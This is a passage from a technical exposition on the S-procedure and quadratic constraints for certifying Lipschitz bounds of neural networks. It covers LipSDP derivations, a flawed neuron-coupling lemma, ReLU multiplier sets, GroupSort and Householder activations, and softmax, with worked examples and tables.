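The condition on q₁ is mild, but the result fails without it. For example, a function that satisfies −δw² ≥ 0 is constant and therefore monotone, so δvδw ≥ 0 follows. Yet δvδw + λδw² takes negative values for every λ, since it equals −1 at δw = 1 and δv = −λ − 1.

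For a single neuron with slopes in [0, 1], the S-lemma shows that the multipliers valid for the whole class are exactly the sums of a nonnegative multiple of the slope matrix and a positive semidefinite matrix. The Lipschitz matrix is an example, since δv² − δw² = 2δw(δv − δw) + (δv − δw)².

### Several premises

With two premises, the procedure can miss a conclusion that is plainly true. The Lipschitz and monotone constraints together imply the slope constraint:

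δv² − δw² ≥ 0 and δvδw ≥ 0 imply δw(δv − δw) ≥ 0.

But no weights λ₁ and λ₂ prove it. In the form

δw(δv − δw) − λ₁(δv² − δw²) − λ₂δvδw,

the coefficient of δv² is −λ₁, so λ₁ must be zero. The coefficient of δw² is then −1, and the form is negative at δv = 0, δw = 1.

Adding the values of each form at (δv, δw) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows why the S-procedure fails. The first premise totals 1 − 1 = 0, the second totals 0 and the conclusion totals −1. Nonnegative weights and a positive semidefinite remainder cannot make the conclusion's total negative, so no S-procedure proof exists. The conclusion is still true because the second vector on its own violates the first premise. In effect, the S-procedure requires the premises to hold only in total over several vectors, not at each one as the actual statement does.

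The loss shows up in Lipschitz bounds. For the earlier function h(v) = v − 2φ(v), where φ has slopes in [0, 1], the slope matrix proves the bound of 1 because δv² − δh² = 4δw(δv − δw). From the Lipschitz and monotone matrices, the best that the S-procedure can do is √5, or about 2.24:

5δv² − δh² = 4(δv² − δw²) + 4δvδw.

At the same two vectors, δv² totals 1 and δh² totals 1 + 4 = 5, so no choice of weights gives a smaller bound. The two descriptions admit the same functions, but one gives a bound more than twice as large as the other. Adding a valid multiplier to a set can therefore improve the bound even if it excludes no further function. On a small ReLU network, Vahedi Noori and colleagues lowered a bound from 1.2528 to 1.1817 by replacing the standard weights with all multipliers valid for a ReLU layer.

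Exactness holds for two premises under stronger conditions. In three or more variables, Pólik and Terlaky require a vector at which both premises hold strictly, and a combination of Q₀, Q₁ and Q₂, with coefficients of either sign, whose form is positive at every nonzero vector. *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) uses a version that also allows constant terms. In two variables, the combination must use only the premises. The example above has no such combination, because a(δv² − δw²) + bδvδw equals a at (1, 0) and −a at (0, 1).

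Pólik and Terlaky call an extension to three or more premises "practically hopeless" in general. Their counterexample, with the signs turned round, has the premise 2.1x₁² − x₂² − x₃² ≥ 0 and the two others that result from exchanging the variables. Together these force each square to be between about 32% and 36% of the sum of all three. It follows that

x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + 2.2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) ≥ 0.

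However, when summed over the vectors (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), each premise gives 0.2 and the conclusion gives −0.6, so again no weights exist. All three premises hold strictly at (1, 1, 1), so the mild condition from the S-lemma is met but is not enough here.

The S-procedure is nevertheless exact for any number of premises when all the matrices are diagonal, because the forms are then linear in the squares of the variables and the classical theory of linear inequalities applies. *A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure* (De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty, 2021) shows that a weaker kind of convexity than the one in Yakubovich's proof also suffices. If all premises hold strictly at some vector, the S-procedure is exact whenever the set of points (q₀(z), −q₁(z), …, −qₚ(z)) becomes convex once every point with larger coordinates is added to it. The paper conjectures that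 this enlarged set can fail to be convex for three quadratic functions, but gives no example. The Lipschitz, monotone and slope forms provide one. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the points (0, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), whose midpoint (−1/2, 0, 0) lies outside the enlarged set, since it would require both premises to hold and the conclusion to fail. *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure* (Chancelier and De Lara, 2026) derives new sufficient conditions from the lowest value that a function takes over all points sharing a given property.

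Any proof the S-procedure finds is still valid. Gokhale and colleagues, for example, need only the easy direction for their stability test, which is that the conclusion holds if suitable weights exist. But if the search for weights fails, the conclusion may still be true.

### An example with two neurons

Consider a network with one input, two neurons and one output,

f(x) = φ(2x + b₁) − φ(x + b₂),

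where φ has slopes in [0, 1]. The weight matrices have norms √5 and √2, so the product of norms bounds the Lipschitz constant by √10, or about 3.16. Adding the slopes does slightly better. The first term changes by at most 2|δx| and the second by at most |δx|, which gives 3.

For the S-procedure, the increments are δv₁ = 2δx, δv₂ = δx and δy = δw₁ − δw₂. There is one premise for each neuron:

δw₁(2δx − δw₁) ≥ 0 and δw₂(δx − δw₂) ≥ 0.

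With weights 2λ₁ and 2λ₂, the form that must never be negative is

ρδx² − (δw₁ − δw₂)² − 2λ₁δw₁(2δx − δw₁) − 2λ₂δw₂(δx − δw₂).

In the order (δx, δw₁, δw₂) its matrix has the rows

- (ρ, −2λ₁, −λ₂),
- (−2λ₁, 2λ₁ − 1, 1),
- (−λ₂, 1, 2λ₂ − 1).

The upper left two-by-two block must itself be positive semidefinite. Its determinant gives ρ(2λ₁ − 1) ≥ 4λ₁², and because λ₁² is at least 2λ₁ − 1, with equality only at λ₁ = 1, no ρ below 4 is possible. At ρ = 4 and λ₁ = 1 the form is zero at the vector (1, 2, 0). A positive semidefinite matrix maps such a vector to zero, and the third row then gives −λ₂ + 2 = 0. So the only candidates are the weights 1 and 2, and they work:

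4δx² − δy² = 2δw₁(2δx − δw₁) + 4δw₂(δx − δw₂) + (2δx − δw₁ − δw₂)² + 2δw₂².

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the premises, and the last two are squares, so |δy| ≤ 2|δx| for all biases and all φ in the class.

This network is small enough to see the result directly. The first term has a slope in [0, 2] and the second has a slope in [0, 1], so their difference has a slope in [−1, 2]. The S-procedure gives the same bound without checking each combination of slopes, and LipSDP applies the same calculation to networks with many layers.

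Less information about the neurons gives a weaker bound. Using only the fact that each neuron has Lipschitz constant 1, the best result is again 3:

9δx² − δy² = 1.5(4δx² − δw₁²) + 3(δx² − δw₂²) + 0.5(δw₁ + 2δw₂)².

If the slope constraints of both neurons share a common weight, the smallest bound is (1 + √10)/2, or about 2.08, at a weight of about 1.32. The common weight merges the two constraints into one, so the S-lemma applies and the S-procedure is exact for the merged constraint. The bound exceeds 2 because the merged constraint admits more functions than the two separate constraints do. For example, it admits orthogonal projections that mix v₁ and v₂, and replacing the two neurons with a suitable projection of this kind gives a slope of exactly (1 + √10)/2.

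| Information used | Bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Product of the norms | 3.16 |
| Lipschitz constant of each neuron | 3 |
| Slopes in [0, 1], common weight | 2.08 |
| Slopes in [0, 1], separate weights | 2 |

The bound of 2 is the best possible for the class, because for ReLU with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, the output rises from 1 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1. With both biases zero, f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) = ReLU(x), and the true constant is 1. The two networks differ only in their biases, which cancel in every increment, so no set of incremental constraints on the two neurons can bring the bound for the second network below 2.

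## The constraints that activation functions satisfy

### One weight per neuron

Most activation functions act on each neuron separately. For a layer whose neurons have slopes in [0, 1], the stacking rule adds up their slope constraints with nonnegative weights t₁, …, tₙ. With these weights on the diagonal of a matrix T, the result is

2δwᵀT(δv − δw) ≥ 0.

This is the standard family of incremental constraints for neural networks, and LipSDP searches over its weights. For slopes in [α, β] the same rule gives

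2(δw − αδv)ᵀT(βδv − δw) ≥ 0,

with the blocks M₁₁ = −2αβT, M₁₂ = (α + β)T and M₂₂ = −2T.

| Activation | Slopes | −2αβ | α + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh | [0, 1] | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | [0, 0.25] | 0 | 0.25 |
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs | [0.1, 1] | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| GELU | [−0.129, 1.129] | 0.29 | 1 |

GELU multiplies v by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below v. Its curve dips slightly for negative inputs, so some of its slopes are negative. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LipSDP, defines slope restriction with α ≥ 0 and states that all activation functions used in deep learning satisfy it. GELU does not, but the constraint also holds when α is negative, so the family covers GELU too.

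The same paper assigns the interval [0, 1] to the sigmoid, which gives a valid but loose constraint. Replacing β = 1/4 with β = 1 has the same effect on the bound as multiplying the next weight matrix by 4, so each hidden layer of sigmoids makes the bound four times larger than necessary, and five such layers make it 1,024 times larger.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives each neuron its own slope interval [αᵢ, βᵢ], which helps when limiting the inputs to a region narrows the range of slopes for some neurons more than others.

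### The coupling error

In the original LipSDP paper, T does not have to be diagonal. For every pair of neurons i and j, Fazlyab and colleagues allow another weight λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, which adds the term

2λᵢⱼ(δwᵢ − δwⱼ)((δvᵢ − δvⱼ) − (δwᵢ − δwⱼ))

to the left side of the constraint. The number of weights grows from n to n(n + 1)/2. They called this variant LipSDP-Network and presented it as the most accurate of three.

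The coupled constraint is false. If the input of one ReLU moves from 0 to 1 and that of another moves from −2 to −1, then δv = (1, 1) and δw = (1, 0). With λ₁₂ = 1, the term equals 2 · 1 · (0 − 1) = −2.

As an ordinary constraint, the same coupling is valid. It then reads

2(wᵢ − wⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0,

and it holds because (vᵢ, wᵢ) and (vⱼ, wⱼ) are two points on the graph of the same function φ, whose slopes lie in [0, 1]. The increments of two neurons come from four points on the graph, and nothing forces the slope between the first two to resemble the slope between the others.

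The published proof has an error in the step from values to increments. It fixes the starting inputs vᵢ and replaces φ by the shifted function δ ↦ φ(vᵢ + δ) − φ(vᵢ), which has slopes in [0, 1] and is zero at zero. It then applies the ordinary constraint to the shifted functions. That constraint requires the same function at every neuron, but the shifted function depends on vᵢ. In the example, it is ReLU(δ) for the first neuron and ReLU(δ − 2) for the second.

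Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, refuted the lemma with a similar pair of ReLU inputs. They also showed how badly the resulting bound can fail, using a network with two tanh neurons:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2, this function stays within 0.0843 of the cosine, and its Lipschitz constant is about 0.93. Both neurons receive the same input change, so δv₁ = δv₂ and the coupled term reduces to −2λ₁₂(δw₁ − δw₂)². Requiring this term to be nonnegative forces δw₁ = δw₂, so the network's output would never change. The semidefinite program therefore certifies every positive number, however small, as a Lipschitz bound.

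Increasing the diagonal weights does not make the coupled family valid. Let T be any symmetric matrix, and consider an increment in which neuron i has slope 1, neuron j has slope 0 and all other inputs stay fixed. Then δw is nonzero only in entry i and δv − δw is nonzero only in entry j, so the form equals 2tᵢⱼδvᵢδvⱼ. Since δvᵢ and δvⱼ can have equal or opposite signs, tᵢⱼ must be zero. This holds for every pair i ≠ j, so T must be diagonal within this block pattern.

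The error does not affect the other two LipSDP variants, which use one weight per neuron or one per layer. The 2019 paper observed that the bounds from the coupled variant almost coincided with a simple lower bound. This closeness is not evidence of accuracy, because an invalid constraint can push the result below the true Lipschitz constant.

The correction spread slowly. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) still uses coupling terms, restricted to a band around the diagonal. In a footnote to *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024), Pauli, Havens and colleagues note that the original lemma is incorrect. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that its weights are diagonal, unlike those in the original theorem. Xu and Sivaranjani also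 use diagonal weights, but still say that dropping the coupling sacrifices accuracy. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues cite the original lemma for the set of weights.

### The complete set for ReLU

One kind of coupling fails, but other multipliers might still relate neurons to each other. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found examples where multipliers outside the diagonal family give better bounds, and they characterised all valid multipliers for a ReLU layer. They had at first conjectured that the diagonal family might contain every incremental constraint on such a layer.

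The construction considers each sign pattern of v and v′ separately and represents the absolute values of their entries by 2n nonnegative numbers. A positive entry a has the output a, and a negative entry −b has the output 0. For a fixed sign pattern, δv and δw are therefore linear in these numbers, and the constraint is a quadratic form in them. A symmetric matrix is *copositive* if its quadratic form is never negative on vectors with nonnegative entries. Two inputs with n entries each have 4ⁿ possible sign patterns, and M is valid exactly when the matrices for all 4ⁿ patterns are copositive.

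If all the matrices are copositive, the constraint holds for every pair of inputs, because every pair has some sign pattern. If one matrix is not copositive, its quadratic form is negative for some nonnegative numbers. Restoring the signs turns these numbers into a pair of inputs that violates the constraint.

For a single neuron there are four patterns. If v = −b and v′ = a, then δv = a + b and δw = a, and the slope constraint becomes

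2δw(δv − δw) = 2ab.

The matrix of this form has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It is copositive but not positive semidefinite, since 2ab is negative when a and b have opposite signs. Exchanging the two inputs leaves the form unchanged, and the form is zero when both inputs have the same sign.

Most of the 4ⁿ conditions are redundant. At each neuron, two positive inputs give δw = δv and two negative inputs give δw = 0. A pair with opposite signs gives the same increments when one of the two absolute values is zero, so it is enough to check the patterns in which v and v′ have opposite signs at every neuron. There are 2ⁿ of these, and swapping v and v′ does not change the form, so 2ⁿ⁻¹ conditions remain, or 4 instead of 64 for three neurons.

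The number of conditions still doubles with every neuron, and each condition is hard to check because testing a matrix for copositivity is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. In practice, Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead require the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. Every such sum is copositive, and a semidefinite program can search for one. Every copositive matrix with up to four rows, which here means up to two neurons, can be written as such a sum. Some larger copositive matrices cannot, so the program can miss valid multipliers, but any it finds are valid.

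The complete set also applies well beyond ReLU. Take any input change d > 0 and any slope s between 0 and 1. A ReLU whose input moves from −(1 − s)d to sd raises its output from 0 to sd, so it has exactly this slope. Since each neuron can do this independently, the increments of a ReLU layer are all the pairs

δw = Sδv, where S is diagonal with entries in [0, 1].

Every layer whose neurons have slopes in [0, 1] has increments of this form, so it satisfies every incremental constraint that ReLU satisfies. The derivative of tanh takes every value in (0, 1], so by the Jacobian form every multiplier valid for tanh is also valid for ReLU. Tanh and ReLU therefore have the same incremental multipliers. The change of variables used earlier for leaky ReLU converts the complete set of these multipliers into the complete set for leaky ReLU.

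### What the additional constraints gain

From the complete set, Vahedi Noori and colleagues derived a new family that couples pairs of neurons correctly. Its basic inequality is

(δv₁ − δv₂)² + 2δw₁δw₂ ≥ 0.

If δv₁ and δv₂ have the same sign, so do δw₁ and δw₂, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs are opposite, the outputs change by no more than the inputs, so δw₁δw₂ ≥ δv₁δv₂ and the left side is at least δv₁² + δv₂². For the counterexample to the old coupling, δv = (1, 1) and δw = (1, 0), the left side is 0. Summing the inequality over any number of pairs with nonnegative weights gives further valid multipliers.

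The S-procedure cannot derive this inequality from the two slope constraints. At δv = (c, c) and δw = (1, 0), the left side is 0, while the first slope constraint with weight 2t₁ contributes 2t₁(c − 1). This is positive when c > 1 and t₁ > 0, so t₁ must be 0, and by symmetry t₂ must be 0 too. With both weights zero, the left side would have to be nonnegative for all δv and δw, but it equals −2 at δv = (0, 0) and δw = (1, −1).

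The new family can improve a Lipschitz bound, as in the function

f(x₁, x₂) = φ(x₁) − φ(0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂),

where φ has slopes in [0, 1]. Diagonal weights give the bound 1.0062. Adding the new inequality lowers it to 1.0039, and the complete set gives 1, which is the exact constant for ReLU.

That the complete set reaches the exact value is no coincidence. For a network with one hidden layer and an invertible first weight matrix W₀, the input change is δx = W₀⁻¹δv. The inequality that a Lipschitz proof has to establish,

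ρ‖W₀⁻¹δv‖² − ‖W₁δw‖² ≥ 0,

is therefore itself an incremental constraint on the hidden layer. Its matrix is valid exactly when √ρ is a Lipschitz bound for all slopes in [0, 1], and the complete set contains every valid matrix. A limiting argument extends this to other weight matrices and to deeper networks. All of the difficulty moves into the copositivity conditions.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared the constraints using the small ReLU network mentioned earlier, which has three inputs, a layer of two ReLUs, a layer of one ReLU and two outputs. The first weight matrix has the rows (−0.575, 0.42, 0.05) and (−0.73, 0.2, −1.02), the second is the row (1.12, −0.63), and the last is the column with entries −0.7 and −1.3.

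| Constraints | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the three matrix norms | 2.53 | – |
| Diagonal weights | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Diagonal weights and the new family | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set, with the copositivity replacement | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs was 1.1817. The bound from the complete set is therefore exact here to the digits shown, while the diagonal bound is 6% too high.

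A hand calculation confirms the value. Let a be 1.12 times the first row of the first matrix, and b be −0.63 times its second row. If the first two neurons have slopes s₁ and s₂ and the third has slope 1, the output changes by at most 1.4765‖s₁a + s₂b‖ per unit change in the input, where 1.4765 is the norm of the last matrix. This expression is convex in the slopes, so its maximum occurs when each slope is 0 or 1. It equals 1.1804 when only s₁ is 1, 1.1815 when only s₂ is 1, and 1.1817 when both are 1.

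The complete set of ordinary constraints requires so much computation that it is limited to very small networks. According to *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), imposing it on all hidden neurons at once is computationally prohibitive. The paper's method divides the neurons into blocks, which may extend across layers, and imposes the constraints within each block. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) extends a smaller family of ordinary ReLU constraints to dynamic multipliers, which relate values at different times.

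### A uniqueness theorem for ordinary constraints

The ordinary constraints of ReLU nearly determine the function. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found that only ReLU and its reflection, min(v, 0), satisfy every constraint in their complete set, which has 2ⁿ copositivity conditions.

The proof needs only a few of the constraints. For ReLU with input v and output w, all entries of w and w − v are nonnegative, so the product of any two of them is nonnegative. In addition, wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) = 0 for every neuron i. These constraints are all quadratic. If another function satisfies them at an input v, then each wᵢ is 0 or vᵢ, and the entries of w and w − v are either all nonnegative or all nonpositive. In the first case w = ReLU(v), and in the second w = min(v, 0).

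An ordinary constraint involves only one input at a time, so the choice between ReLU(v) and min(v, 0) can vary from one input to the next. For example, the function that equals ReLU(v) when v₁ ≥ 0 and min(v, 0) otherwise satisfies all the constraints. The published theorem does not account for such functions and needs the additional assumption that the function is continuous. With two or more neurons, a continuous function cannot switch between the two candidates, because they agree only at v = 0. With a single neuron it can switch at zero, so the identity and the zero function also satisfy the constraints.

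Nothing similar holds for incremental constraints, since every layer with slopes in [0, 1] satisfies all those of ReLU.

### Activations that act on groups of neurons

In some activation functions, each output can depend on several entries of the input. GroupSort divides the neurons into groups of equal size and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is the MaxMin function described earlier. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants use such functions because they preserve the length of gradients, whereas ReLU sets part of the gradient to zero.

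The diagonal family does not apply to them. If the input of MaxMin moves from (0, 1) to (2, 1), the output moves from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so δv = (2, 0) and δw = (1, 1). The second entry of the output changes although the second entry of the input does not, and δw₂(δv₂ − δw₂) = −1.

Pauli and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, base their constraints on two properties of sorting. First, it has Lipschitz constant 1. Sorting two vectors leaves their lengths unchanged and can only increase the sum of the products of matching entries, so it cannot increase the distance between them. Second, sorting preserves the sum of the entries. For each group, with 1 standing for the vector of ones, this gives

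λ(‖δv‖² − ‖δw‖²) + γ((1ᵀδv)² − (1ᵀδw)²) ≥ 0.

The weight λ must be nonnegative, but γ can have either sign because its term is always zero. In the MaxMin example, the first bracket is 4 − 2 = 2 and the second is 4 − 4 = 0. The preserved sum gives two other zero terms, but leaving them out did not change the bounds in Pauli and colleagues' tests on feedforward networks. Without them, the MaxMin constraint has two weights per pair of neurons, as many as the diagonal family.

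The *Householder activation* generalises MaxMin in a different way. For a fixed vector h of length 1, it leaves v unchanged if hᵀv > 0 and otherwise reflects it in the plane perpendicular to h. Setting h = (1, −1)/√2 gives MaxMin. The activation never changes the component of v perpendicular to h, and the constraints use this property in place of the preserved sum.

Since MaxMin can be written in terms of ReLU, new constraints might seem unnecessary. Pauli and colleagues tried the form

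max(v₁, v₂) = v₂ + ReLU(v₁ − v₂) and min(v₁, v₂) = v₂ − ReLU(v₂ − v₁),

and the best Lipschitz bound from the diagonal family was √2, although the true constant is 1. The two ReLUs have opposite inputs, so their slopes always add up to 1, but the diagonal constraints treat them as independent. If both had slope 1, a step δv = (1, 0) would change both outputs by 1, and the length of (1, 1) is √2.

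The loss comes from using two ReLUs, and it disappears if one ReLU serves both outputs. The Householder activation has the form

w = v + 2hr, with r = ReLU(u) and u = −hᵀv.

Since h has length 1, expanding the square gives

‖δv‖² − ‖δw‖² = −4δr hᵀδv − 4δr² = 4δr(δu − δr).

The right side is a multiple of the slope constraint for the single ReLU, so the diagonal family proves the exact Lipschitz constant of 1. This form also includes the unchanged component automatically, so it carries at least as much information as the new constraints.

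For one Householder group, the description is complete. The increments of the activation correspond exactly to the pairs (δv, δr) with δr(δu − δr) ≥ 0. This single quadratic inequality can hold strictly, so the S-lemma applies. Every valid incremental multiplier, written as a quadratic form in δv and δr, is therefore a nonnegative multiple of δr(δu − δr) plus a nonnegative quadratic form. No copositivity condition arises, whatever the group's size. For ordinary constraints, Vahedi Noori and colleagues also obtain a complete set without copositivity, consisting of two semidefinite conditions, one for each linear piece.

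The ordinary and incremental sets also differ here. The Householder activation preserves the length of every vector, so ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² ≥ 0 is a valid ordinary constraint, but it fails as an incremental constraint because the left side is 2 − 4 = −2 in the MaxMin example.

When GroupSort acts on groups of three or more, the Lipschitz and sum properties no longer exclude every change that sorting cannot produce. For example, they allow δv = (2, −1, −1) and δw = (−2, 1, 1), which have equal lengths and equal sums. Sorting only permutes values, so along the straight line between two inputs, each output always changes at the same rate as one of the input entries. Each entry of δw is therefore a weighted average of the entries of δv, so in this example it cannot be below −1, which rules out the −2.

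Pauli and colleagues compared the bounds on MaxMin networks they had trained to recognise handwritten digits with more than 96% accuracy. The table shows some of the results. Each sampled value is the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs, so it is a lower bound on the true constant.

| Network | Sampled | New constraints | Two ReLUs per pair | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 32 units | 34.64 | 38.55 | 40.28 | 42.46 |
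| 5 layers of 64 units | 232.21 | 386.81 | 623.4 | 520.73 |
| 8 layers of 64 units | 257.63 | 722.34 | 1,683.7 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers of 64 units | 523.85 | 22,842 | – | 84,384 |

For the first network, they could also compute the largest value over all possible orderings in the groups, including orderings that never occur together. The new constraints came within about 2% of this value, which was 37.75. In the two medium-depth networks, the form with two ReLUs did worse than the simple product of norms.

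With 18 layers, the bound from the new constraints is more than 40 times the sampled value. The true constant could lie anywhere between the two, because random inputs can easily miss the steepest part of a deep network.

### Softmax

Softmax turns a vector of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so every output depends on every input. Fazlyab and colleagues used the fact that softmax is the gradient of a convex function to derive the constraint 2δwᵀ(δv − δw) ≥ 0, which has a single weight for the whole vector.

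This constraint corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of 1, but *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the correct value is 1/2 in every ℓₚ norm, including the Euclidean norm. In the Euclidean case, the Jacobian of softmax is a symmetric matrix J, and for a direction η the value ηᵀJη is the variance of the entries of η under the softmax weights. The variance of numbers in an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared length. If η has length 1, any two of its entries differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most 1/2.

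The eigenvalues of J therefore lie between 0 and 1/2, which makes 2J − 4J² positive semidefinite. This is the Jacobian form of a sharper constraint,

2δwᵀ(δv − 2δw) ≥ 0.

It means softmax is cocoercive with κ = 2. Suppose two scores start equal and the first rises by 1. The weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.731, 0.269), so δv = (1, 0) and δw = (0.231, −0.231). The left side is then about 0.035, close to its minimum of zero, while the older constraint leaves a margin of about 0.25.

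Other bounds on softmax use the spread of the score changes instead of their Euclidean length. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) proves that the absolute changes of the weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score change. In the example, the sum is 0.462 and the bound is 0.5. Adding the same number to every score change affects neither the softmax weights nor this bound, but it can make ‖δv‖ arbitrarily large. The paper uses the bound to certify attention, the part of a transformer that uses softmax to set how strongly each position in a text influences the others.

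## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a whole network

### Deriving LipSDP

LipSDP applies the S-procedure from the two-neuron example to every neuron of a network at once. Take a network with input x, output y and two hidden layers,

w₁ = φ(W₀x + b₀), w₂ = φ(W₁w₁ + b₁), y = W₂w₂ + b₂,

whose neurons all have slopes in [0, 1]. The layers act one after the other, but the analysis can treat them as a single large layer. Let v = (v₁, v₂) collect the inputs of all neurons and w = (w₁, w₂) their outputs. Then w = φ(v), and the weights appear only in linear relations between increments:

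δv₁ = W₀δx, δv₂ = W₁δw₁, δy = W₂δw₂.

The biases have cancelled. Fazlyab and colleagues write the same step for any depth as Bz = φ(Az + b), where z lists the input and the outputs of all hidden layers, A contains the weight matrices, and B selects the neuron outputs from z.

The stacked layer satisfies the standard constraint with one nonnegative weight per neuron. With the weights of the two hidden layers on the diagonals of T₁ and T₂, it reads

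2δw₁ᵀT₁(W₀δx − δw₁) + 2δw₂ᵀT₂(W₁δw₁ − δw₂) ≥ 0.

The goal is ‖δy‖² ≤ ρ‖δx‖². By the S-procedure, it is enough that

ρ‖δx‖² − ‖W₂δw₂‖² − 2δw₁ᵀT₁(W₀δx − δw₁) − 2δw₂ᵀT₂(W₁δw₁ − δw₂)

is never negative, whatever vectors we insert for δx, δw₁ and δw₂. The matrix of this form has nine blocks:

| | δx | δw₁ | δw₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δx** | ρI | −W₀ᵀT₁ | 0 |
| **δw₁** | −T₁W₀ | 2T₁ | −W₁ᵀT₂ |
| **δw₂** | 0 | −T₂W₁ | 2T₂ − W₂ᵀW₂ |

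The weight matrices W₀, W₁ and W₂ are fixed by training, so the unknowns are ρ and the diagonal entries of T₁ and T₂, which all enter the matrix linearly. LipSDP minimises ρ subject to this matrix being positive semidefinite, and √ρ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the matrix has 984 rows and there are 201 unknowns.

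The corner blocks are zero because the input reaches the second hidden layer only through the first. Each further layer adds one row and one column of blocks, which are nonzero only on the diagonal and next to it, so the matrix is *block-tridiagonal*. For slopes in [α, β], the off-diagonal blocks are multiplied by α + β, and the first two diagonal blocks gain the terms 2αβW₀ᵀT₁W₀ and 2αβW₁ᵀT₂W₁.

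*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses an equivalent matrix in which δy has its own row. It describes LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative with polynomial-time guarantees. This claim is slightly too strong, because the pairwise constraints of Vahedi Noori and colleagues can improve on LipSDP and also lead to a program of polynomial size.

A small example shows the matrix with numbers. Put one more neuron in front of the earlier two-neuron network:

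h = φ(x + b₁), p = φ(2h + b₂), q = φ(h + b₃), y = p − q.

At ρ = 4, with weight 4 for the first neuron and weights 1 and 2 for the other two, the matrix in the order (δx, δh, δp, δq) has the rows

- (4, −4, 0, 0),
- (−4, 8, −2, −2),
- (0, −2, 1, 1),
- (0, −2, 1, 3).

Its quadratic form is 4(δx − δh)² + (2δh − δp − δq)² + 2δq², which is never negative, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 2. No smaller bound holds for all biases, because for ReLU with b₁ = b₂ = 0 and b₃ = −2, the output rises from 2 to 4 as x goes from 1 to 2. The product of the norms gives only the weaker bound √10 ≈ 3.16.

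### One weight per neuron or per layer

The version above is called LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses a single weight for each hidden layer, so T₁ = t₁I and T₂ = t₂I. This reduces the number of unknowns for the digit classifier from 201 to three, and raises the bound in the small example from 2 to 2.08. The original paper's third variant, LipSDP-Network, relies on the invalid coupling between neurons.

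Even LipSDP-Layer never gives a worse bound than the product of the norms. With one weight per layer, the identity used for a single neuron also shows that a layer of neurons does not increase distances. Setting t₂ = ‖W₂‖² and t₁ = ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖² then gives exactly the product of the norms, and the program optimizes over the weights, so its bound cannot be larger.

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one weight per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, which uses one per layer, on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory. For one hidden layer of 500 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 3. For 3,000 neurons, they took 735 and 473 seconds. LipSDP-Neuron took nine times as long with 3,000 neurons as with 1,500. For deep networks, they computed bounds for groups of five layers and multiplied the bounds together. This way, a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons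 each took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer.

The paper also compares LipSDP's bounds with those of two earlier methods, CPLip and SeqLip, on digit classifiers with five hidden layers and more than 97% accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave the smallest bounds, close to the norm of the matrix product Wₙ⋯W₁W₀, which the paper treats as a lower bound on the true constant.

That norm is a lower bound on LipSDP's result, because LipSDP's bound holds for every activation with slopes in [0, 1]. The identity function is one of these, and using it as the activation turns the network into a linear map with exactly this norm. The norm can, however, exceed the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so its constant is 1, but multiplying its weight matrices gives 2. The comparison therefore shows that LipSDP comes close to the worst case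 over all activations with slopes in [0, 1], but leaves open how close it comes to the constant of the trained network.

### Certifying other properties

In the derivation, the Lipschitz inequality is only the conclusion that the constraints must imply. Hashemi and colleagues replace it with the quadratic form in (δx, δy) given by any symmetric matrix Q. If this form minus the weighted constraints is never negative, Q is a valid multiplier for the whole network. They write out the matrices for Lipschitz bounds and for the stability of a feedback loop. Their abstract also lists one-sided Lipschitz continuity, invertibility and contraction, whose matrices follow from the table of common properties.

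For a one-sided Lipschitz bound, the form is 2(ρ‖δx‖² − δxᵀδy). In the block matrix, 2ρI replaces ρI, the term W₂ᵀW₂ disappears, and −W₂ and its transpose fill the two zero corners. The program can still minimise ρ. With p = φ(x + b₁) and q = φ(x + b₂), the function y = p − 3q has slopes between −3 and 1. Its Lipschitz constant can be as large as 3, but

δx² − δxδy = δp(δx − δp) + 3δq(δx − δq) + (δx − δp)² + 3δq²

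shows that its one-sided constant is at most 1.

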